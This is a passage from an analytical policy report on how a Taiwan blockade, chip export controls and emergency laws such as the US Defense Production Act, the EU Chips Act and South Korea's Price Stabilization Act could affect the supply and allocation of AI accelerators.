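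TSMC's factories need materials such as Japanese light-sensitive chemicals and imported helium, and their machines need regular servicing by Dutch, American and Japanese toolmakers. No one has published how much of each input TSMC holds. Its stocks of some would probably last for months, as neon and helium stocks did elsewhere, but a factory stops when it runs out of any one input.

An invasion could also destroy the factories. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to them, and ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced lithography machines remotely. Some American commentators have suggested that the United States should plan to destroy the factories itself, but according to a Council on Foreign Relations article, it can keep China from taking over TSMC without doing so. Factories that survived a blockade could restart within months, while replacing destroyed ones would take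 years.

### How long the electricity would last

Taiwan imports about 96 per cent of its energy. In 2025 it generated 48 per cent of its electricity from natural gas, 35 per cent from coal, 13 per cent from renewables and 1 per cent from nuclear power, according to CSIS. It stores enough gas for about 12 days and enough coal for about 40. The legal minimum for gas reserves will rise to 14 days in 2027. Taiwan also has 140 days' worth of crude oil, but oil generates little of its power.

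The Iran war tested this system in 2026 by cutting off LNG from Qatar, which had supplied about a third of Taiwan's imports. Taiwan's government replaced the lost cargoes by spending an extra $620 million on the spot market and arranging mutual help with Japanese and South Korean buyers. It did not have to ask people to use less power. In the buffer formula, the lost share s was about 0.33 and the replacement share r was nearly as large.

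In a complete blockade, s is 1 and r is 0 however many suppliers Taiwan has, because all of them deliver by sea. Taiwan plans to raise the American share of its LNG from about 10 per cent in 2025 to 25 per cent by 2029, which would help if the Strait of Hormuz closed again but not in a blockade. All the gas arrives through three terminals (Taipei Times, 2026). Restarting a closed nuclear plant would help a little, but not before 2028.

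Chip factories could keep running after Taiwan's natural gas ran out if the government gave them priority for electricity. TSMC uses 9 per cent of Taiwan's electricity, and coal, renewables and other sources could still provide about half of normal output. CSIS calculated that if no shipments got through, coal would run out by the ninth week and electricity would fall to 20 per cent of normal. TSMC's usual consumption would then be 45 per cent of the remaining supply (9 / 20), but hospitals, water pumps and other emergency services would need nearly all of that supply. A complete blockade would therefore probably stop chip production within about two months, even if no other input ran out first.

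### What the war games found

*Lights Out?* (Cancian et al., 2025) reports on 26 CSIS war games set in 2028. Each turn represented a week, and a game could last up to 20 turns. After every turn, models calculated how many merchant ships were available, how many reached Taiwan and how much electricity their cargo would provide.

In 21 of the games, the organisers fixed how far each side could escalate. China had four levels: boarding ships, using submarines and mines, openly attacking ships at sea, and a wider war. Taiwan and the United States also had four, from Taiwan defending only its own waters to American strikes on the Chinese mainland. In the other five games, the players could escalate or negotiate as they chose.

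| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese submarines and mines against Taiwan, with American weapons but no American forces | China destroys 40 per cent of inbound ships |
| Chinese attacks at sea against American and Taiwanese convoys | Electricity falls to 35 per cent of normal, then recovers fully by week 20; more than 100 merchant ships lost |
| A wider war, with Chinese strikes on Taiwan's grid and American bases | Electricity meets 24 per cent of demand; 33 American and Taiwanese warships and 153 merchant ships lost |
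| Five games with free choice | Two end in general war |

Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports the losses in the wider war. It also describes a more favourable game in which most of Taiwan's electricity demand was met. In that game, Taiwan had strengthened its grid, plenty of merchant ships were available and the United States fought more aggressively.

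The convoy result matters most for AI compute because it suggests that even a successful defence could interrupt chip production for weeks. This is an inference, since Cancian and colleagues modelled electricity rather than chip factories. They also assumed that Taiwan would resist and that nobody would use nuclear weapons, and they left out sanctions and a counter-blockade of China. The games can't be used to estimate the odds of any outcome, because the organisers chose the scenarios to explore different conditions.

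*The First Battle of the Next War*, an earlier CSIS report, simulated an invasion of Taiwan 24 times. The defenders usually won, but Taiwan's economy was devastated. An American victory might therefore preserve Taiwan's independence but not the supply of accelerators.

### What the economic models estimate

Bloomberg Economics estimated the effects of a blockade and a war by combining losses from chip shortages, disrupted trade and falling financial markets. For the blockade, it assumed the world would lose all of Taiwan's chips for a year, and the United States and China would put 50 per cent tariffs on each other's goods. It also assumed industries would cut output in line with their chip supply, by 60 per cent for advanced electronics and 30 per cent for cars and other users of older chips.

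| Estimate | Scenario | World GDP, first year | US GDP, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade without lethal force | About −2% | n/a |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Blockade lasting a year | −5.3% | −3.2% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War between the United States and China | −9.6% | −6.6% |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, 2022 | Loss of Taiwan's chips | n/a | −11% |

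In the war scenario, the world loses about $10.6 trillion. Rhodium's estimate is much lower, but Rhodium called it a minimum because it could not count every knock-on effect. The two US estimates for losing Taiwan's chips differ by a factor of more than three, which shows how much the loss depends on whether companies can find substitutes or must stop work for lack of one part.

Bloomberg's estimate that a year-long blockade would reduce Taiwan's GDP by 12.5 per cent is hard to accept, because an economy with a fifth of its normal electricity for ten months would surely lose far more. The estimate makes sense only if fuel keeps arriving while chips cannot leave. Bloomberg also expects a real blockade to be broken or lifted well before a year has passed.

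None of these models measures AI compute. Bloomberg warns that its figures for the United States may be too low, because a sudden lack of chips could end the AI investment boom and bring down share prices. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 study that traced chips through the American and Chinese economies and found China 2.7 times as exposed to supply shocks. That result covers the whole economy, including the Chinese factories that put imported chips into phones and computers, so American AI developers could still be more exposed than Chinese ones.

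### Installed accelerators would keep running

A blockade would stop new accelerators from arriving without switching off those already in data centres. The effect on each country therefore depends on how much compute it already has and how fast it had expected to add more.

Suppose the world has 100 units of installed AI compute on the first day of a blockade. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world total tripled in 2025. Suppose also that, without the blockade, the United States and China would have kept tripling their compute every year, and that a third country with 1 unit had planned to grow fivefold each year.

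China would still make some accelerators. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. If the world total tripled in the year before the blockade, about 67 of the 100 units were new. Nvidia's share, at roughly 60 per cent, was 40 units, so Huawei made at most

0.04 × 40 = 1.6 units.

Suppose, generously, that Huawei then doubles its output each year, adding 3.2 units in the first year and 6.4 in the second, and that nobody else makes any.

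| Installed compute | Start | One year, no blockade | One year, blockade | Two years, no blockade | Two years, blockade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 216 | 72 | 648 | 72 |
| China | 10 | 30 | 13.2 | 90 | 19.6 |
| Latecomer | 1 | 5 | 1 | 25 | 1 |

After two years the United States has as much compute as it started with, but only a ninth of what it had expected. It starts with 7.2 times as much compute as China, and this falls to 5.5 times after one year and 3.7 times after two. At that rate China would overtake the United States in the fifth year. If Huawei's output stayed at 1.6 units a year, China would take almost 40 years to catch up.

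A blockade would stop the latecomer from narrowing its gap with the United States. The United States would still have 72 times as much compute after two years, instead of about 26 times as much without a blockade, and the latecomer would have to rent whatever capacity others would spare. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies already own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, and they would have good reason to keep scarce capacity for themselves.

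The example does not reflect that Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona plants could supply some chips to the United States, or that sanctions could deprive Chinese foundries of foreign parts and materials. It also leaves out accelerator failures. If 5 per cent of accelerators failed each year and nobody could replace them, about a tenth of the original stock would be gone after two years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion could reverse the West's advantage in AI chips and give China a decisive lead in AI. On these figures, the reversal would take years. But Chinese developers already use far less compute to make models only a few months behind the best American ones on sale. If American companies could no longer train much larger models, their Chinese rivals might close the gap in models well before China caught up in AI chips.

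Even a short blockade would have lasting effects. Suppose it lasts three months and factories need another four to resume normal exports. If supply then continues from where it left off, compute runs seven months behind its old path. With the total tripling every year, the delay divides it by

3^(7/12) ≈ 1.9,

so the world would have only a little over half the compute it would otherwise have had, until foundries made up the lost production.

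### Do chip controls make an attack more likely?

Taiwan's chip industry may act as a "silicon shield", protecting the island because both China and the United States would suffer if it stopped. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* that US controls have weakened the shield by pushing China to learn to manage without TSMC, while American AI companies depend on it completely. In *TSMC Risk*, Thompson adds that if AI were about to give the United States an unassailable military advantage, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles and without an invasion.

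Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that cutting off Taiwan would hurt American AI most before the Arizona plants can work independently, which they think is unlikely before 2030. Chinese leaders who believed they were losing the AI race might therefore prefer to act early. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also give reasons China might hold back: its economy is fragile, its army has little combat experience, and its leaders may not believe that a decisive breakthrough in AI is near.

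The main objection is that China's claim to Taiwan has little to do with chips. Hsiao points out that the claim long predates advanced AI, and that Chinese regulators are considering whether to stop their own companies from using foreign foundries, including TSMC. A government planning to seize TSMC for its capacity would be unlikely to do that. McKinney answers this kind of objection in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024) by arguing that China may want Taiwan for political reasons and still be deterred by the prospect of losing Taiwan's chips. The logic is right, but it doesn't show that the loss would be large enough to change China's decision.

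A blockade would still badly damage China's economy, because its factories use many Taiwanese chips. US controls have cut China off from only the most advanced ones, so it has little left to lose in advanced accelerators but much to lose elsewhere. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a year's blockade would reduce China's GDP by 8.9 per cent, nearly three times the American loss.

Supporters of the controls argue that keeping China weaker makes an attack less likely. Advanced chips help run autonomous weapons and military command systems, so a country with fewer of these chips may be less confident of winning. This would matter most if the danger of war were greatest in the next few years. But if the controls made Chinese leaders expect to fall further behind, those leaders could also decide to attack sooner.

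Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, think the shield is the whole supply chain rather than TSMC alone. A captured TSMC factory would be useless without Dutch machines, American design software and Japanese chemicals, so China cannot capture the industry by force. They argue that broad controls encourage China to replace each of these suppliers, which would eventually leave it with less to lose from an attack. They want narrower controls with clear conditions for lifting them. They concede that their case assumes the risk of war is spread over many years, and that someone who expects an attack soon might reasonably prefer to keep the technological lead.

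Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines may have opposite effects on China's dependence. A ban on buying Nvidia's accelerators gives Chinese companies less to lose if TSMC stops production, while a ban on the machines keeps China dependent on imports by making it harder to build a replacement for TSMC. Thompson would therefore sell China chips but not the machines. Pottinger's *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* also considers whether tighter machine controls could help deter China by prolonging its reliance on imported chips, but warns of significant costs to the United States. Washington has restricted both, so the net effect on deterrence is unclear.

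No public evidence shows that chip controls have made Chinese leaders more or less likely to attack Taiwan. The absence of a blockade since the October 2022 controls is consistent with either effect. The argument that controls raise the risk is most plausible if Chinese leaders come to believe that AI will soon decide the balance of power and that Taiwan's factories are the only thing keeping China behind.

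### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan also decides who may use its chip industry. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list, so Taiwanese companies now need Taipei's approval to send them strategic high-tech goods, in addition to complying with US rules. The listing also covers materials and equipment that Taiwanese firms might have sold to Chinese chip factories.

Under a separate policy, which officials call the N-1 rule, TSMC's foreign plants must stay at least one generation behind its most advanced process in Taiwan. Taiwan's legislature passed a law to support the rule in 2025. heise online's *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US* noted that the law changed little, because TSMC already introduced its newest processes in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* reported that the law would also penalize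 violations.

Officials have since described a stricter N-2 rule, which requires a two-generation gap. If TSMC were making 1.4-nanometre chips in Taiwan, it could make nothing finer than 1.6-nanometre chips abroad, according to Taiwan News. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* reports that TSMC's second Arizona plant, due to start making 3-nanometre chips in 2027, might break this rule. The plant would comply only if officials counted A16, a variant of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, as a new generation.

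The rule gives the United States a continuing reason to protect Taiwan, but also means that Arizona's factories could not replace Taiwan's best ones in a blockade. The gap may matter less than it seems for accelerators, since Nvidia does not always use the newest process. Blackwell, for instance, uses the four-nanometre process that Arizona already has.

The United States has used tariffs to encourage companies to make chips there instead of in Taiwan. Under a trade deal announced in January 2026, it agreed to lower its tariff on most Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent. Taiwanese companies pledged to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees worth another $250 billion. While a company is building a chip factory in the United States, it can import chips equal to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying the special chip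 tariffs. Once the factory is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times. This rewards companies for building in the United States but lets them keep most of their production in Taiwan.

The two governments have also discussed Taiwan's sales to China. In June 2026 Taipei was considering restricting AI chip sales to all customers in mainland China, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that Taiwan did not then treat unauthorised exports of these chips to China as a crime, and that its leaders were uneasy about restricting such a profitable industry. US rules already cover the most advanced accelerators made in Taiwan, so new restrictions would mainly help enforcement, by letting Taiwanese prosecutors act against local server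 dealers whom American officials cannot easily reach.

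## Emergency laws for directing scarce chips

A blockade, fire or war can leave chip companies with more orders than they can fill. Each company normally decides which customers wait, within the limits of its contracts. Several governments can overrule that decision in an emergency, but mainly for factories on their own territory. Neither the United States nor the European Union can give a binding order to TSMC's plants in Taiwan, where most leading accelerators are made.

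| | United States: Defense Production Act | European Union: Chips Act crisis stage | South Korea: Price Stabilization Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An approved defence, energy or homeland security programme needs the goods | A serious chip shortage keeps critical sectors from getting or repairing essential products | Soaring prices and shortages threaten daily life and the economy |
| Who decides | The Commerce Department and agencies it authorises | Member states activate the stage and the European Commission issues orders | The government, after the cabinet has considered the measure |
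| Main power | Put some orders first, or divide up the whole supply | Demand information, put some orders first, buy jointly | Direct production, deliveries and exports for up to five months |
| Payment to the supplier | The usual price | A fair and reasonable price | Buyers still pay for the goods |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both | For ignoring a priority order, 1.5 per cent of average daily turnover per working day | Three years in prison or a fine of 100 million won |

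### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The original act allowed the government to requisition property and set prices and wages, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Officials therefore cannot use the act to seize accelerators, but they can still decide whose order a supplier fills first.

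eCFR's *Part 700—Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, the online text of the rules, sets two ratings that give an order priority. A DX order goes ahead of a DO order, and both go ahead of unrated orders. If two orders with the same rating conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date comes first. A supplier cannot refuse a rated order because it has promised its output to ordinary customers, and it cannot charge the government more than it charges those customers.

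Suppose a server maker in Texas has 1,000 finished servers set aside for a cloud company and then receives a DO order for 200 of them, due on Friday. If it can't meet the deadline any other way, it must divert 200 servers from the cloud company. The act protects the server maker from damages for delays caused by obeying the order, but the cloud company gets no compensation for its lost time.

Ratings also pass down the supply chain, because a company with a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers. The eCFR text gives the example of semiconductors for a navigation system. For an accelerator, the server maker would pass the rating to Nvidia, and Nvidia would pass it to TSMC, which has no legal duty to obey it in Taiwan. A rating is therefore most effective on accelerators already in the United States and on the few production steps that take place there.

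Companies also may not use a rating to order more than they need or to request delivery earlier than they need it. They need specific permission to use a rating for production equipment, so a chipmaker filling a Pentagon order does not automatically get priority for a lithography machine.

The rules cover services as well as goods, so the government could probably place a rated order for rented compute. This would help it sooner than an order for new chips, because a cloud company would have to move other customers off machines that are already running.

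Data centres might also benefit from the act's energy provisions. A project that adds to domestic energy supplies can apply for a rating on equipment such as transformers. The Energy Department must find the equipment critical and essential, and the Commerce Department must find it scarce. A developer building its own power station might qualify, but a data centre that only consumes electricity would have a weaker case.

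### Dividing up the whole supply

The Commerce Department has a stronger power for shortages that ratings cannot solve. eCFR's *Subpart F—Allocation Actions* describes three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside could require Nvidia to reserve a tenth of its accelerators for rated orders it has not yet received. A directive could require a factory to switch from graphics cards to data-centre chips. An allotment could cap the number of accelerators for a particular use, such as advertising.

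Before issuing such an order, the department must write a plan that estimates the damage to civilian buyers. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the Commerce Secretary must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship. The president must approve that finding. The department must spread the burden fairly among suppliers, but the rules don't require it to do the same for their customers.

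An allocation order can also work as an export control. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to stop exporters from shipping certain masks and gloves abroad without its approval. During a shortage, a similar order could keep accelerators in the United States, including those bound for allies, which the supply conditions in the January 2026 export policy do not cover.

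### The act in late 2026

The government has used other parts of the act for chips and compute. In 2021 the Commerce Department warned chip companies that it could force them to disclose their inventories and customers. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report large training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Biden also used the act to fund circuit boards and advanced packaging, but with only $50 million.

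The best-known uses of the Defense Production Act in 2026 concerned weapons and energy. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes a June memo that lets munitions companies make voluntary agreements with the government to fix supply problems. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump invoked the act in October to finance oil production and refining. In early December the Interior Department issued procedures for rated orders and allocation orders for energy, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). Such orders could send scarce fuel to a data centre or divert it to someone else.

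Voluntary agreements might suit an accelerator shortage better than the kind of priority ratings used for weapons orders. They would give Nvidia, AMD and Google some protection from antitrust law when discussing how to share packaging capacity or memory. But those companies would then be deciding among themselves how much to leave for smaller rivals.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. A stopgap law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, moved the deadline from 30 September. Congress let the powers lapse in October and November 2025. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones during a lapse, but they can arguably still place orders under contracts that already had a rating. The Congressional Research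 Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the sections that never expire, including the protection from damages and the power to make voluntary agreements.

Another short extension of the act looks likely. The last stopgap funding measure also extended the act, and Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reports that budget negotiators will probably extend stopgap funding until March 2027.

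A longer renewal could narrow the power to rate orders. The president can now use this power whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence. A House bill would extend the act to September 2031 but also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. The new requirement may matter less than it seems, because the president could declare a national emergency in a serious chip shortage. The Interior Department relied on a declared energy emergency to issue its December rule without first inviting comments.

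In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilisation into a general tool for economic intervention. That criticism could also apply if a president invoked the law during an accelerator shortage, because the military's use of AI makes a defence purpose easy to claim, even when most of the chips would run commercial products.

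### The crisis stage of the EU Chips Act

The European Union wrote its emergency powers after the pandemic chip shortage, when carmakers stopped production lines for lack of cheap parts. Under the Chips Act of 2023, it can use these powers only if disruptions cause a significant shortage that keeps critical sectors from getting, repairing or maintaining essential products, with serious harm to society, the economy or security. The Commission assesses the evidence and consults a board of national officials. The Council of member states then decides by qualified majority whether to activate the crisis stage, for up to 12 months.

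Activation gives the Commission three powers. It can require chip companies to report their capacity and current disruptions, with fines of up to €300,000 for false or missing answers. If at least two member states ask, it can buy chips on their behalf. As a last resort, it can issue a priority-rated order that takes precedence over a factory's other obligations. The chips must go to critical sectors, which include health, energy, transport, defence and digital infrastructure.

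Priority orders bind only plants that have accepted a special status under the act and other companies that agreed to such orders in return for public money. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden agreed to them when Germany offered it up to €5 billion. But that plant will make chips at 12 nanometres and coarser, which suit cars and industrial machines. No factory in the EU makes leading AI accelerators, so a priority order could not get any made.

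The EU did not activate the crisis stage during the Nexperia shortage of autumn 2025. Activating it so early would have been hard to justify. It would also have done little good, because the Commission had no more power than the Dutch government to get finished parts out of China.

In September 2025, the Commission opened a consultation on revising the act. Until the emergency powers are activated, companies answer the Commission's questions voluntarily, so officials may lack the information they need to show that the trigger has been met. A revision that gave the Commission earlier access to data on chip inventories would help. Earlier access would not give Europe a foundry for accelerators, and wider priority powers could discourage companies from building one.

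### South Korea's power over deliveries

South Korea makes most of the world's HBM, so its emergency law could affect accelerators more than Europe's. Under the Price Stabilization Act, the government can direct producers, importers and exporters when rising prices and shortages threaten daily life and the economy. It can change their production plans, order them to release goods and adjust exports.

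South Korean officials used this power in November 2021, after China restricted exports of urea. Diesel vehicles need a fluid made from urea to control their exhaust, and South Korea had bought nearly all of its industrial urea from China. The government told sellers to supply the fluid through filling stations and limited car drivers to 10 litres at a time. Similar export controls now apply to gallium and rare earths.

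Under the same law, the government could in theory order SK Hynix to supply memory to Korean phone makers before Nvidia. It has little reason to do so, because South Korea earns enormous sums from HBM, depends on American tools and helium, and would struggle to show that a shortage of accelerators threatened ordinary households. But if power cuts or shortages of chipmaking gases sharply reduced Korean output, domestic phone and car makers would have a stronger claim to priority, and foreign AI companies would have no say in the decision.

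### A foundry with three customers

A hypothetical foundry makes 10,000 wafers a month. An American defence contractor has a DO-rated order for 3,000, the European Commission has issued a priority order for 3,000, and a cloud company has a commercial contract for 4,000. A fire then cuts output to 7,000.

The factory's location determines which legal obligations apply. The table assumes that the foundry divides any output that the law doesn't commit elsewhere among the remaining orders, in proportion to their size. American commercial law generally requires a fair division of this kind when an unforeseen event excuses a seller from full delivery, but a contract can set different terms.

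| Location of the factory | US-rated order | EU order | Cloud contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 3,000 | 1,714 | 2,286 |
| Dresden, with an American owner | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Taiwan | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,800 |

In Arizona, only the American rating has legal force, and the European order counts as an ordinary contract. In Dresden, the European order binds the factory, while the American rating binds its owner, which accepted the order in the United States. Both orders can be filled from 7,000 wafers, so the laws do not yet conflict. The cloud company bears the whole shortfall and gets a quarter of what it ordered, although output has fallen by less than a third.

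Emergency law has the least influence in Taiwan, the most important case for accelerators, because neither government's order is binding there. TSMC might still favour the Pentagon for political reasons, or the cloud company because it is TSMC's largest customer.

The two laws conflict if the priority orders grow beyond what the foundry can make. Suppose the American order in Dresden is for 4,500 wafers and the European one for 3,500. Together they need 8,000, so the foundry is 1,000 short even if the cloud company gets none. The American rules require the owner to fill its rated order regardless of other orders. The Chips Act puts the European order ahead of any other obligation, and neither law makes an exception for the other.

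The European penalty would probably worry the company more. With turnover of €7.3 billion a year, or €20 million a day, it could have to pay €300,000 for every working day of non-compliance. The American fine is tiny, but wilful violations can also lead to prison. Under the American rules, a company that cannot reconcile its rated orders should ask officials for help, so in practice Washington and Brussels would have to negotiate over the missing 1,000 wafers.

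During the crisis stage, a chip company in the EU must tell the Commission if it receives a priority order from a foreign government. If that order would seriously affect critical sectors, the Commission can respond with its own priority order.

The cloud company's right to damages depends on which law governs its contract. The Chips Act protects the foundry from liability only under contracts governed by the law of a member state. If the contract is under New York law, the foundry would have to rely on the American act, which protects it for delays caused by the American order. A lawyer would then have to work out which of the 3,000 missing wafers were diverted under each order.

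### What allies have promised each other

The United States partly makes up for its lack of legal power abroad through arrangements with more than a dozen countries, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Each partner asks its companies to put American defence orders first, and the Pentagon offers help in return. These promises are voluntary and could cover accelerators for military use, but Taiwan, where such a promise would be most valuable, has no arrangement.

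Pax Silica has a much wider scope. The United States launched it in December 2025 with a declaration on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom were among the first signatories, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026. Members say they will cooperate on investment, protect sensitive technology and reduce risky dependencies. The declaration covers accelerators, but it gives no member a right to buy them and has no formula for sharing a shortage.

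Membership in the declaration did not help South Korea and Japan replace the helium they lost during the Iran war. Qatar signed in January and lost its helium production in March, and the two countries then had to find other supplies through gas companies and their own diplomacy.

Early-warning agreements promise even less. The Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement, in force since February 2024, has 14 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and India. They have agreed to identify critical goods, monitor risks and talk quickly if one of them asks for help. The EU and the United States exchange information about chip disruptions under a separate arrangement, which they have used to monitor the gallium and germanium markets. A few weeks' notice can help a factory decide whether to fill its tanks. But a warning can also start the hoarding that governments hope to prevent, and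 it does not oblige anyone to share.

### Stocks of metal and stocks of chips

Governments have been more willing to stockpile minerals than chips. Japan keeps a reserve of rare metals, with a standard target of 60 days of national use. It does not publish how much of each metal it holds, but if it held 60 days of yttrium and imports fell by 70 per cent, as they did in 2026, the stock would cover the shortfall for about 86 days (60 / 0.7). In February 2026 the United States announced Project Vault, a mineral reserve for participating manufacturers to draw on, with a $10 billion loan from the Export-Import Bank.

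Neither reserve holds accelerators, which makes sense because, unlike gallium, they become outdated in storage. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, speed doubles every 1.43 years, so a new accelerator would be 4.3 times as fast as one stored for three years. Simple chips such as Nexperia's are better candidates for stockpiling because they are cheap and change slowly, and a shortage of them can stop a whole production line. For advanced chips, it makes more sense to keep the reserve running in a data centre and change who uses it in an emergency.

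### Who waits longest

A university cannot give its own order a priority rating. It needs a government sponsor with an approved programme, and most research has no such sponsor. Hospitals have a better claim, since both American and European law recognise health needs. But a hospital that uses AI to read scans usually rents its computing power through a software supplier. A priority order for chips would not apply to that supplier's cloud account, and the Chips Act gives no power to reserve rented compute.

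Small firms mostly rent too, so they depend on how a cloud company divides its share. Suppose the cloud company in the Dresden example normally uses half its 4,000 wafers for its own AI models, sells 1,500 wafers' worth of compute under long contracts and rents out the last 500 by the hour. If it receives only 1,000, it cannot fully supply even the long contracts, and customers who rent by the hour may get no new capacity. They could keep using existing machines only as long as no customer with a stronger contract wanted those machines.

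Countries without a foundry or an agreement have even less protection. A ministry in Nairobi can't issue a binding order to any company in the accelerator supply chain, and it buys too little for Nvidia to protect its place in the queue. If sellers serve governments first and long-term customers next, instead of allocating by price, a late buyer may be unable to get chips at any price.

### Public compute

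Governments can own or rent accelerators for people who would be last to get them on the open market. In January 2023 an American task force proposed a National AI Research Resource for universities and small firms, costing $2.6 billion over six years. A pilot began in 2024 with donated and existing capacity. The United Kingdom's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 accelerators of roughly H100 class. That is substantial for research, but only about a sixteenth of the compute that Washington approved for the Abu Dhabi company G42 in 2025. India instead subsidises access to tens of thousands of accelerators that private companies operate.

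The Trump administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in the 2027 defence budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The request was nearly 18 times the size of the research proposal, and none of it was meant for universities or hospitals. Defense Daily reports that it was part of a special budget package, which the White House budget director, Russell Vought, has since acknowledged will probably not advance.

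A public reserve of computing power could run ordinary research on most days and set aside, say, a fifth of its capacity for hospitals and public services when commercial supply fails. It could be a permanent version of the group that American agencies, companies and universities formed in March 2020 to pool supercomputers for COVID-19 research. That group grew to more than 40 members, who matched the best proposals from researchers to available machines.

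Critics reasonably object that accelerators lose value quickly, so the government would have to replace them every few years or offer researchers obsolete machines. Officials might also choose projects badly, or give computing time to whoever has the best political connections. Vouchers for commercial clouds would be cheaper to set up and let users pick the newest chips. But vouchers are least useful in a shortage, because cloud companies may already have promised their capacity to others.

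A government has to build a reserve of accelerators while chips are available, because buying them during a shortage takes them from other buyers and pushes up the price. With TSMC's capacity sold out in late 2026, a large new public order would probably displace smaller commercial buyers, including some of the firms the reserve was meant to help. The law would also have to specify who may use the reserve in an emergency. Otherwise the armed forces could claim a public cluster just when hospitals and universities needed it most.
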